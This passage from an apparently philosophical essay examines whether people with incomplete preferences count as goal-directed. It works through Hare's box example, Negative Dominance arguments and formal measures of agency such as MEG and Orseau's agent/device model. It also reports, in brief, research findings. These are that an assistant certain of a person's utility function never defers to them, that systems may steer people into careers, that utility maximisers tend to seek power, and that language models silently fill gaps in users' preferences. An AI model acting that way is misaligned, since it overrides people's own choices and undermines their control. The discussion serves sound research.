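|---|---|---|
| Right-hand box | Music at £41,000 | Law at £61,000 |
| Left-hand box | Law at £60,000 | Music at £40,000 |

It is clearly permissible to take the right-hand box. Hare asks whether the graduate *must* take it, and finds strong arguments on both sides.

If the graduate could look inside, they would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin had landed. They already know this, so it seems that they may take either box now. But the extra £1,000 is a reason to take the right-hand box, and no comparable reason favours the left. Each box also gives an even chance of law or music, and the right-hand box pays £1,000 more whichever career it holds. If there were only one box, and the graduate could take it with or without the extra £1,000, they would obviously have to take the money, and that choice offers the same chances as the choice between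 two boxes.

Hare leans towards prospectism, on which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the person's preferences. The graduate must then take the right-hand box, because every completion ranks the higher salary in each career above the lower one. The right-hand box has an expected utility of 56 on one of the graduate's two utility functions and 66 on the other, compared with 55 and 65 for the left-hand box.

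Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness, which says that it is always permissible to choose a competitive option. An option is competitive if, however the world turns out, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. Both boxes are competitive, so the graduate may take either.

They also reject Hare's argument that the money is a reason on one side only. Suppose a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a suit shop voucher and which gets a casual clothes voucher. It then adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin landed heads, a suit to each box. You would much prefer the casual voucher with a suit to anything else on offer, and only the left-hand box can contain that combination. You should clearly take the left-hand box, even though, counting the items separately, both boxes give you the same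 chance of each voucher and of a suit, and the right-hand box also has a dollar.

The example shows that we cannot simply add up separate items, but it does not refute prospectism, which considers whole outcomes and can recommend the left-hand box here.

They have a further objection to the comparison with a single box. Suppose a die decides where the items go, so that the odds are one to five. With a single box, you should take the dollar whatever the odds, whereas with two boxes, prospectism now permits taking either box. They find this mismatch surprising, but Hare can naturally reply that we should expect the verdict to change, because one box is now more likely to contain law and the other music, so they no longer offer the same chances.

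In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare in such cases. They defend Stochastic Dominance, which is roughly the principle that you should prefer a gamble that gives you the same chances of outcomes you like better. By this principle, you should prefer the right-hand box, because it offers the same jobs with the same odds, each at a higher salary.

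Never swapping has the same structure as taking the left-hand box. Whichever way the coin lands, its result is no worse than that of always swapping, but always swapping gives the same even chance of law or music with a higher salary in law. On Hare's view the graduate must not follow the plan of never swapping, while on Bales and colleagues' view the graduate may. Both views allow the graduate to take the right-hand box or to always swap, so neither requires a person with gaps to give up the extra money.

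### Two dominance arguments against gaps

Two more recent arguments use a weaker principle called Negative Dominance. It says that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. This allows Hare's right-hand box to be better than the left, because law at £61,000 in the right-hand box is better than law at £60,000 in the left.

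Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a shopper who prefers more apples and more oranges but has no preference about some exchanges between them. The shopper would neither prefer to gain four apples and lose two oranges nor prefer to keep what they have. The same is true of gaining four oranges and losing two apples. Now let a coin decide which exchange takes place. On average, the shopper gains

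½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1 apple and ½ × (−2) + ½ × 4 = 1 orange.

On average, the coin toss gives the shopper an extra apple and an extra orange, which they would certainly like, so it seems that they should prefer the toss to what they have. But they will get only one of the two exchanges, and they prefer neither to what they have, so Negative Dominance implies that they should not prefer the toss.

The unanimity rule favours the toss, because if one utility function counts only apples and the other only oranges, both go up by one on average. The rule satisfies Independence, the axiom that a preference between two lotteries stays the same if we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with a third. Lederman shows more generally that preferences with gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance, given some other plausible conditions. Complete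 preferences can satisfy both, so the conflict could be used to argue against gaps. Lederman keeps the gaps, gives up Independence, and proves that a theory of this kind is consistent.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, do use Negative Dominance to argue against gaps, but in the value of outcomes that affect several people. Suppose the lives of an artist and a banker are incomparable, and a slight improvement to the artist's life makes no difference. A coin toss will settle the careers of two sisters, and we can choose between two lotteries:

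| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Elder an artist, younger a banker | Elder a banker, younger an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both artists, with slightly better lives | Both bankers |

If the two lives are incomparable, it seems each outcome of Lottery 1 is incomparable with each outcome of Lottery 2. By Negative Dominance, Lottery 2 is not better. But each sister has an even chance of either career in both lotteries, and Lottery 2 improves the artist's life. Lottery 2 therefore offers each sister a better prospect, so it is better overall by a principle called Personal Good. Someone who accepts both principles and the modest assumptions behind the example must deny that the two lives are incomparable.

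Tarsney and colleagues think that believers in gaps would most naturally give up Negative Dominance, particularly if they regard a gap as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Bales and colleagues cannot do this, because they hold that a gamble cannot be better than another if its result is no better however the world turns out. It follows that a gamble also cannot be better if none of its possible results is better than any possible result of the other. Anyone who compares gambles this way must therefore accept Negative Dominance, and can keep gaps only by rejecting Personal Good and Independence.

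These arguments show that people with gaps must break some principle, but breaking a principle need not make anyone worse at pursuing their goals. A shopper who follows the unanimity rule violates Negative Dominance, since they want the coin toss without preferring either result to what they have. The policy still serves them well if such tosses are common. After ten tosses, they would have more apples and more oranges about two times in three, and they could never end up with fewer of both. A shopper who obeys Negative Dominance can get the same benefit by considering all ten tosses together, because some of the possible totals are better than what they have now. They miss it only if they consider each toss separately and refuse them all.

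### How much gaps cost

Gaps can still leave people worse off. Schelling wanted an encyclopedia and would have bought either of the two in the shop, but he went home with neither, which was worse by his own preferences than buying either one. Other people make a series of swaps that ends in a worse job, or stay where they are and miss gains they could have had with a little planning. The wider the gap, the more they can lose before their preferences rule out another swap. Someone with gaps between almost all their options would have little to guide their choices, and we might well doubt that they were pursuing goals.

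However, people do not need complete preferences to avoid these losses. Schelling needed only to notice that leaving with nothing was the worst option. The graduate has to remember the salary they turned down, consider the offers they can foresee, and sometimes follow a plan even when they do not prefer its next step. People do these things imperfectly, but complete preferences would not remove the need for memory and foresight. Someone who gives creative value a precise weight but forgets deadlines and never thinks beyond the next offer will probably get less of what they want than a careful person who cannot rank law and music.

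A person with gaps in their preferences can still pursue goals well, though the defender's reply also implies that their pursuit will break down where the gaps are. Suppose the graduate picks music arbitrarily. They may then practise every day, move to a city with more orchestras, and turn down work that clashes with auditions. They prefer good teachers to bad ones and paid concerts to unpaid ones, and those preferences guide almost everything they do next. They could have pursued a legal career just as well. If they leave music only when law offers more than they once turned down, their lack of a preference between the careers need not cost them any money.

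## Which definitions of goal-directedness require complete preferences

People with gaps in their preferences can pursue goals well, so the argument now turns on premise 3, that a given definition of goal-directedness requires complete preferences. Most recent definitions come from researchers who want to know whether an artificial system has goals. Few of them mention completeness, so we have to look for it in the mathematics. We can ask three things about each definition:

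1. What does it fit to the agent's behaviour? This might be a utility function, a set of beliefs and desires, or a score on a task.
2. Does that object rank every pair of options?
3. What happens to an agent that does not fit? The definition may exclude the agent or only give it a lower score.

Suppose a definition tests for goal-directedness by fitting a complete preference ranking to a person's behavior. It misclassifies people with incomplete preferences if it counts none of them as goal-directed, and it underrates them if it only gives them a lower score for goal-directedness.

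### Agents as maximisers of expected utility

On the simplest definition, an agent is goal-directed if its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that researchers often give a possible agent a utility function, which they justify with theorems that satisfying such axioms is equivalent to maximising expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents the utility maximiser as one of two main views of what an agent is, and lists completeness as the first axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

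This definition requires an agent to have a single utility function, which ranks every pair of options, so Maya and Ben do not count as goal-directed. Alice, who wants to be a musician but judges neither career better, is also excluded if preferences are judgments of desirability. Even one gap in a person's preferences excludes them, including a gap between options they will never face, because the axioms cover every lottery over every outcome.

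Levine gives two reasons to expect agents to maximise utility. The first is that agents with intransitive preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, so competition may favour agents with transitive preferences. This gives little reason to expect complete preferences, since people with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by remembering what they have turned down. The second is that developers train many artificial agents with a numerical reward. This reason does not apply to Ben, who was not trained that way, and Levine adds that trained systems often do not adopt the reward as their own goal.

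The second view in the survey comes from neuroscience and describes agents without referring to utility. An agent has a goal distribution, which assigns high probability to the observations it wants, and it acts to bring them about. For example, a creature whose distribution favours a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. This still requires complete preferences. Any bounded utility function on observations equals the logarithm of some goal distribution plus a constant, so the distribution ranks every pair of observations. If it makes law at £61,000 more probable than law at £60,000, it cannot make music exactly as probable as both. The theory also includes a reward for gaining information, but adds it to the other rewards, so each policy has a single total that can be compared with any other.

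Some formal tests determine only whether a system *can* be interpreted as pursuing a goal. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) take a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the world's state, and check whether the system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about that state and acting optimally on them. A system either passes or fails for a given problem. Biehl and Virgo do not argue that all agents are rational or have goals, so a person who fails might still be another kind of agent.

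McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, use a similar idea: the agent maximises the probability that some success event occurs. A probability is a single number, so this also ranks every pair of policies. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. A graduate who picks evenly might count as pursuing something that either job would achieve. But interpretations that single out one pattern of behaviour exist only for deterministic systems, so no goal of this kind could single out the graduate's even picking.

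### Orseau's agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) takes a graded approach, calculating the probability that a system is an "agent", which pursues a goal, rather than a "device", which only reacts to its inputs. The agent model has a utility function and picks an option with the highest utility, splitting ties evenly, except for errors at a fixed rate. In the experiments, the device model learns how often the system takes each action in each context. The two models start with equal probabilities, which Bayes' rule updates as the system acts.

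They tested this on a triangle moving around a small grid with coloured balloons. The method classified the triangle as a device with near certainty when it ran in circles for 25 steps, and as an agent with near certainty when it went straight to a balloon. After 100 random moves, the probability that it was a device was 92%.

To apply the method to the graduate, suppose they repeatedly face three menus: law at £61,000 or £60,000, music or law at £61,000, and music or law at £60,000. Treat each menu as a context, and let the possible goals be the 13 ways of ranking three jobs with ties allowed, all equally likely at the start. The formulas in the paper then give these probabilities that the chooser is an agent:

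| Chooser | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher law salary, picks evenly between music and either law job | 4% | Almost 0% |
| Takes law at £61,000 over both others, picks evenly between music and law at £60,000 | 46% | 95% |
| Takes the higher law salary, always picks music over law | 87% | Over 99% |

The chooser in the middle row has complete preferences with one tie. A utility function explains their even picking exactly, and more data confirm this, although the picking looks suspicious at first. The person in the top row has a gap in their preferences, and no ranking of the jobs produces their choices. On the agent model, many of their picks therefore have to be errors. More data count against that model because the errors all fall on menus that include music, a pattern that the device model can learn and the agent model cannot.

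The method tolerates some inconsistency. In one experiment the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent model to switch goals, with a probability that falls over time, and the method then clearly favoured the agent model. A graduate who chose law for several years and music for the next ten would therefore score well as an agent, but one who wavered on every occasion would not.

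The definition gives a probability that a system is goal-directed, so strictly speaking it assigns people with incomplete preferences too low a probability rather than ruling them out. In practice, a probability near zero has the same effect, and anyone who classifies systems by the more probable model will classify the graduate as a device.

Xu and Rivera also compare two sources of behaviour. One version of their measure is how many times likelier a policy is when someone draws a reward function at random and finds a near-optimal policy for it than when someone draws the policy itself at random. If the graduate goes through the three menus once and only exactly optimal policies count, there are eight possible patterns of choice, and six of them fit a strict ranking of the jobs. Each of those six scores (1/6) ÷ (1/8) = 4/3, and the two cyclic patterns score 0. A graduate who always chooses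 the higher law salary over the lower one but picks evenly on the other two menus produces a cycle one time in four, so their average score is 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. Choosing at random on all three menus gives the same average, so the graduate's firm preference for the higher salary doesn't raise their average score.

### The maximum-entropy measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues some utility function than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For an agent with policy π and a utility function U, it is

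MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

D runs over the agent's decisions, Pa_D is what the agent can observe when it makes each one, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. Π_U contains the most random policy for each achievable level of expected utility, so the measure can detect goal-directedness in incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. If we do not know the utility function, we take the highest score over a class of utility functions.

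In a choice between two options, the most random policy follows the soft-max rule:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably the agent takes the option with more utility. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and its error rate falls toward zero as β grows. If a mouse can go left or right and goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69 nats.

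Now take the graduate with the gap, who always chooses law at £61,000 over law at £60,000 and picks evenly between music and either. The measure does not change if we rescale the utilities, so we can set β to 1 and the utility of music to 0. The graduate treats music the same way against both law jobs, so the best fit puts music halfway between them, with law at £61,000 at d and law at £60,000 at −d. Write σ(x) for 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The improvement on guessing, summed over the three menus, is

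log σ(2d) + log σ(d) + log σ(−d) + 3 log 2.

Increasing d improves the model's prediction of the choice between the law jobs but worsens its predictions of the choices involving music. The best compromise satisfies σ(2d) + σ(d) = 3/2, which gives d ≈ 0.756. The fitted model predicts that the graduate chooses the higher law salary 82% of the time, law at £61,000 over music 68% of the time, and music over law at £60,000 68% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, and the score is 0.354 nats.

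The graduate always takes the higher law salary and otherwise tosses a coin. A correct description of this behaviour gains log 2, or 0.693, on the first menu and nothing on the others. A fully decisive chooser could score 3 log 2, or 2.079.

| Chooser | Best single utility function | Correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly between music and either law job | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Prefers law at £61,000, indifferent between the other two | 1.39 | 1.39 |
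| Always picks music over law | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The graduate with the gap scores 1.73 below the maximum, but only 0.34 of this comes from requiring a single utility function. The other 1.39 is lost because nobody can predict a coin toss, and a chooser with complete preferences loses points for ties in the same way.

These figures agree with the formula if we treat the three menus as separate decisions and give each job the same utility in all of them. If we model a single decision with a menu drawn at random, the formula averages over the menus, and the score is 0.118 out of a maximum of 0.693. Either way, the graduate's score is 17% of the maximum.

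The percentage is also low because most of the menus fall inside the gap. If we add law at £45,000, which the graduate ranks below music, and law at £75,000, which they rank above it, there are ten pairs of jobs, and the graduate has a firm preference in eight. The best utility function places the two new jobs very far from the others, and can come as close as we like to 5.21 out of a possible 6.93, or 75%. A correct description gains 5.55. Someone's score therefore falls only a little if the gaps in their preferences cover few of their choices.

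Letting the utility function depend on the menu removes even this loss. MacDermott and colleagues allow this, since the function can depend on any variables the observer chooses, including ones the agent does not affect. It can then favour law at £61,000 when the alternative is another law job and rank music level with law otherwise. The score rises to 0.693, the same as for the correct description. But menu-dependent functions can fit almost any pattern of choice. Someone who always chose law at £61,000 over law at £60,000, law at £60,000 over music, and music over law at £61,000 would also get a perfect score. Once utility depends on the menu, the measure no longer tests for completeness or transitivity.

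Suppose the graduate *always* picks music. A utility function that puts music first, law at £61,000 second and law at £60,000 third predicts every choice, and the score is 2.079. We can no longer detect a gap from the choices, because Alice, who wants to be a musician, would choose this way, and so would Ben if the music letter were always on top of the pile.

MEG scores are therefore too low for people with incomplete preferences when their choices vary, and are at the maximum when their choices do not vary. Neither result excludes these people from being goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

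### When the tester supplies the goal

All these measures treat a clumsy agent much like an unmotivated one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π* in Π_c of E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀]).

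R is the agent's return on the task, π₀ is a policy that acts at random, and Π_c contains the policies available to an agent with capabilities c. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

They estimated abilities by testing parts of a task separately. In one task, language models had to build the tallest tower they could from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The models took fewer measurements per block when they had to build a tower than when they only had to measure, and most built worse towers than they could have. On another task no model performed perfectly, but two came close to full goal-directedness because they used the limited skill they had.

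The return is a single number, so it ranks every pair of outcomes, but this ranking comes from the task rather than from the agent's own preferences. Suppose an employer asks Ben to find the best-paid of three law jobs, at £59,000, £60,000 and £61,000. A random choice would pay £60,000 on average. If Ben finds the job at £61,000, his score is (61 − 60)/(61 − 60) = 1, and his inability to rank law and music does not affect it.

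The gap in Ben's preferences would matter if the tester's goal ranked options that Ben can't rank. Suppose the tester gives music 65 points and law 60, and Ben picks each half the time. He averages 62.5, the same as random choice, so his score is 0. That score is correct, because the measure tests whether Ben pursues the tester's goal, and he doesn't. It doesn't show how well he pursues his own.

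A gap in someone's preferences can still lower their score indirectly. Everitt and colleagues point out that people and animals always trade an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. If Ben has no preference between another hour of searching and an hour of rest, he may stop early on some days and lose points. But a person with a firm preference for rest would lose more. Anything that competes with the task lowers the score, whether or not the person can rank it against the task.

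### Dennett's intentional stance

Several of these measures try to formalise an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that does not require a utility function. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs and desires.

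Dennett says that reasoning from these beliefs and desires will yield a decision "in many—but not all—instances". We can predict that Ben will not take law at £59,000 when £60,000 is on offer, that he will reply before Friday, and that he will turn up to rehearsals if he accepts the music job. We cannot predict which job he will accept, but the strategy works for almost everything else he does that week. It would fail for someone who had preference gaps between nearly all their options, which seems the right result.

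The intentional stance assumes rationality, but the ideal of rationality Dennett starts from in *True Believers* doesn't include a complete ranking of options. It is an ideal of belief, in which people believe everything their beliefs imply and never contradict themselves. Dennett then revises it downward as circumstances dictate. A defender of completeness might reply that a rational agent must have complete preferences, but Aumann and many later philosophers doubt this.

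One of Dennett's examples suggests how an observer could credit people with more complete preferences than they have. A customer asks for some baked beans, and the waiter asks how many. The customer had no particular number in mind, but life in a society with language often pushes people to state desires more exact than the ones they had. They may then acquire an interest in getting what they asked for. A forced choice between law and music can likewise push someone to state a preference they didn't have, and an observer may mistake the answer for a preference the person already had.

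### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

The graduate scored 0.35 or 0.69 on the same choices, depending on whether we let utility vary with the menu. Two papers from 2025 argue that every measure requires decisions like this.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these conditions. For example, the boundary of a person using a stick might be at the hand or at the tip of the stick. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal of setting it to 20°. If a utility function gives every outcome the value zero, every action is optimal, so any behaviour fits it. Ruling out such empty goals requires a further principle,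 such as the preference for maximum entropy in MEG, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise similar objections to MEG in particular. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and an observer has to decide which goals to test for. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so aimless wandering looks the same as a search. MEG also models a single agent in a world that does not respond to it, whereas two mice racing for one piece of cheese have to reason about each other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

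Looking inside the system might seem to help. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model mazes to solve and found that its behaviour could mislead. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. They also recovered a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves from its internal activity. Similar evidence about Ben might show that he took the top letter without weighing the jobs.

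Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be identified from a system's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier failed to predict each network's task from its weights. This suggests that the same goal can look very different inside different systems. It is compatible with the maze result, which concerns the activity of one network on a known task. An observer would still have to decide what inside Ben would count as a preference for music.

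These arguments show that a score means little until we know which options, goals and error models the observer allowed. Once the observer has fixed those, the graduate's choices determine the score, so it isn't a matter of opinion. Dennett similarly calls belief a perfectly objective phenomenon that we can discern only by adopting the predictive strategy. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who relies on the intentional stance has to give up objective measurement.

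A defender of completeness could argue that if goal-directedness depends on the frame, people with gaps in their preferences may be goal-directed in one frame and not in another, so no definition is mistaken. But Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and one reasonable test is whether it handles the clearest cases. A frame in which Ben does not count as pursuing goals because he cannot rank two jobs does badly on that test.

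### Which definitions get people wrong

| Definition | What it fits to behaviour | People with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility axioms | One utility function | Misclassified |
| Orseau and colleagues | A utility function with errors, against a device | Underrated, and misclassified if we go by the likelier model |
| MacDermott and colleagues | The most predictive utility function | Underrated if their picks vary |
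| Everitt and colleagues | Performance on a given task | Neither |
| Dennett | Beliefs and desires that predict behaviour | Neither |

The verdicts on the two measures in the middle of the table assume that utility depends only on the jobs. Premise 3 is clearly true of the definition by axioms, so the argument works against that definition without changes. An objector to the graded measures has to argue instead that they give the wrong scores. Ben's case is an example. His MEG score is 0.35 if his two letters arrive in a random order each time, but 2.08 if the music letter always arrives last and lands on top, although his preferences are the same and he is no better at pursuing his goals.

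## How a definition can respond to the human case

A definition of goal-directed agents built on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms excludes Maya, Ben and the graduate who cannot rank law and music. Its defender might reply that people act as if their preferences were complete, that completeness is an ideal people approximate, or that a technical term need not apply to people. If none of these replies works, the defender can drop completeness and look for a weaker condition.

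### Treating people as if their preferences were complete

Suppose an observer averages the graduate's two weights for creative value, 10 and 30 points, to get 20. Music then ranks level with law at £60,000. This single function agrees with all the graduate's strict preferences. It ranks a higher salary above a lower one in the same career, music above law at £45,000, and law at £75,000 above music. If a definition requires only that some complete ranking fit an agent's strict preferences, the graduate satisfies it.

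But 15 points fits those preferences just as well and puts law at £60,000 ahead of music, while 25 puts music ahead. The observer gains nothing by picking one function where all the fitting functions agree, because the graduate already had a preference there. Where they disagree, the ranking comes from the observer's choice of function rather than from the graduate's preferences.

The chosen function may also fail to predict what the graduate does. Suppose they choose three times. First they take music over law at £60,000, which fits any weight of 20 or more. Next they take law at £60,000 over music, which leaves only 20. Then they turn down law at £61,000 for music, which requires at least 21. Their preferences allow all three choices, but no single weight fits all of them.

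Knowing the graduate better might not help, because how they fill the gap could depend on which consideration comes to mind first, what they happened to read that week, or a coin they have not yet tossed. An observer who knew all this could perhaps predict the choice, as someone who saw Ben's pile of letters could predict that he would take the music job. But the prediction would be based on the pile of letters, not on a ranking of careers.

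The observer can rescue the single function by calling some of the choices mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show what this does to a rational person. They imagine someone with two utility functions who has to choose between options they cannot compare, and who combines the functions with a slightly different weight each time. Suppose the graduate's weight for creative value varies around 20 with a standard deviation of 2. When law pays £61,000, they take it whenever the weight is below 21, which happens with probability

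Φ((21 − 20)/2) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They take music the other 31% of the time, and an observer who assumes a single utility function counts those choices as errors. If the observer expects errors of the same size everywhere, they will also expect the graduate to take law at £60,000 over law at £61,000 31% of the time, which the graduate never does. Benavoli and colleagues' formula avoids this by making the errors larger where the person's two functions disagree more. That fits the choices, but only because the second utility function has come back in through the error term.

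The misreading matters in their model because a machine assistant is learning what the person wants. If the assistant is certain of the person's utility function and treats the person as error-prone, leaving the decision to the person is never its best action. If a rational person can instead report that two options are incomparable, no other action beats leaving the decision to them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise the related worry that a system programmed to treat certain careers as best might steer people into them before they have formed a preference.

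One can easily complete someone else's preferences without noticing. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models, including GPT-5.2, rankings of single items and asked them to compare bundles. For some pairs of bundles, the ranking did not determine which one the person would prefer. The models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20, and they seldom flagged this as an assumption. Someone with the same ranking could instead prefer 20 good items to one excellent item.

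Sometimes a task needs a complete ranking. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that must pick a path at every moment. It adds up safety, comfort, progress and energy use with weights that engineers set by testing, and nobody claims that the weights are ethically correct. Wang also describes researchers who simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donor livers across the United States. Each rule ranks every patient when an organ arrives, which settles who gets it. The difficult comparison comes in choosing between the rules, which means trading total deaths against fair access for different regions, and the researchers left that choice to policymakers.

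Wang argues that a system designed to optimise cannot recognise a hard choice. If it combines its objectives into one score, every pair of options is either ranked or tied. If it lists the options that no other option beats on every objective, the list does not distinguish gaps from ties or from clear preferences. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on the list if they serve different objectives. Wang sets language models aside because they can describe a choice as hard without facing it. The observer who scores creative value at 20 is in the optimiser's position and has to record the graduate's gap between law and music as a tie.

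### Completeness as an ideal

A defender of completeness can treat the utility maximiser as an ideal that people approximate. Physicists often describe a pendulum as if there were no air, and the fact that real pendulums slow down is not an objection to that description. Even some critics accept part of this view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment as evidence of gaps in people's preferences, and conclude that utility functions represent those preferences at best approximately.

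As the air gets thinner, the pendulum's swing approaches a single limiting motion, so there is a fact about how it would move without air. The graduate's case differs in this respect, because the range of weights could narrow to 12, 20 or 28. At £60,000, a graduate with a weight of 12 takes law and one with a weight of 28 takes music, and nothing about the actual graduate makes either the ideal version.

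An ideal of goal-directedness should also make people better at pursuing their goals as they approach it. A better memory passes this test. If it saves the graduate from trading down from law at £61,000 to law at £60,000, they gain a point on both of their utility functions. Closing the gap need not bring a gain on both. If they settle on 12 points for creative work and take law, they give up 10 points by the standard that values it at 30. If they settle on 28 and take music, they give up 10 points by the other standard. Someone who faces many similar trades might do better on both functions by settling on a weight, but planning ahead would also secure those gains. In a single choice between careers, settling on a weight gives the graduate a new goal, and their old goals do not determine which new one to adopt.

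Wang similarly says that if Sartre's student deliberates and decides to join the fight, he has "remade" himself, which he would not have done by tossing a coin. Wang adds that if the student had formed a preference easily, we would think something was wrong with him and trust him less. This intuition is about character, and an untroubled student might be very effective in the resistance. But it suggests that a gap in preferences can be a good response to the options. If so, a person without one would not be closer to an ideal.

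Idealisation works better for gaps that come from lack of time or information. Given unlimited time, Ben would compare even a free holiday with a broken leg, and he could only prefer the holiday. Economists sometimes call all incompleteness "bounded rationality", as if every gap were of this kind. Wang objects that no flaw in the student's thinking makes his choice hard, and accuses Zhi-Xuan and colleagues of making the same mistake as the economists. The charge seems unfair, since they discuss the limits of human thinking separately from incommensurable values, and say that our reasons are not enough to settle some choices. Even an idealised Ben could still lack a preference between the two job offers.

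### Whether a technical definition has to fit people

A third defence is that "goal-directed" is a technical term, and that its users may define it as they like. Scientists do sometimes overrule ordinary classification. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists reclassified them as mammals. The change was useful because we can infer that an animal breathes air and feeds its young on milk if we know it is a mammal, but we can infer much less if we know only that it lives in the sea and has fins. Biologists could also explain the earlier mistake, since whales look like fish, and their change left most fish in the category.

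A definition that excludes people would need similar advantages. The best argument for one is that it supports theorems. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can describe them with a single utility function and work out what follows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite such results, including proofs that for many utility functions, an agent that maximises expected utility will seek power over its environment. But they point out that these results usually need assumptions about the utility function beyond the axioms, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function.

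The revised category might also have very few members. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara's (2022) result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms. They add that many artificial systems already in use only very roughly maximise anything. If people, animals and most machines all fall outside the definition, it excludes nearly everything we would ordinarily call a goal-directed agent.

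Redefining a familiar term also makes it easy to argue badly. Someone might say that advanced machines will be goal-directed because goals are useful, citing human achievement as evidence. They might then say that goal-directed agents maximise expected utility by definition. But the evidence comes from people with gaps in their preferences, whom the definition excludes, so it does not support the conclusion that advanced machines will maximise expected utility. Writers can avoid this risk by using the existing term "expected-utility maximiser" for the technical category. Wang, who uses "optimiser" this way, says that people are not always optimising but does not deny that they are agents.

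Clear cases also constrain a definition only partly. People are paradigm cases of things that pursue goals, but not everything they do is goal-directed. When Ben takes the music job, wanting a job explains why he accepted one of the offers. Nothing he wants explains why he took music *rather than* law, and a definition can reasonably imply this. It is mistaken only if it implies that, because of this one comparison, Ben does not pursue goals. Clear cases also don't settle how a definition should classify unclear ones, such as thermostats.

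### Weaker definitions

The most direct repair is to replace the single utility function with a set of them and the unanimity rule. Wang proposes building machines this way, with several reward models that weigh the machine's objectives slightly differently. The machine would prefer an option if every model scored it higher, and would be indifferent if every model scored the options equally. If the models disagreed, it would report a hard choice. A small improvement to one option would often not remove the disagreement, as in the graduate's case.

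The functions in the set have to be reasonable ways of weighing the options. If one counted only pay and the other only creative value, they would never both rank law above music, even if law paid £1 million a year. The definition would then imply a gap where the graduate has a firm preference. Wang raises this problem with the example of the Holocaust and the cake.

Language models provide some evidence that a set of rankings can describe behaviour better than a single utility function. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that a mixture of several rankings often explained the models' inconsistent choices better than one utility function with noise. On a set of moral dilemmas, models whose overall rankings disagreed could still share some of the underlying ones. In a mixture,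 one ranking decides each choice, so it differs from the unanimity rule. But the result suggests that apparent noise around one ranking may be a conflict between several.

Another approach starts from choice and requires only that the agent never take an option when it prefers another, which is Sen's standard. According to *Ever since Ellsberg*, the economists Eliaz and Ok (2006) stated such a condition in terms of choices by weakening the usual consistency axiom so that incomplete preferences can satisfy it.

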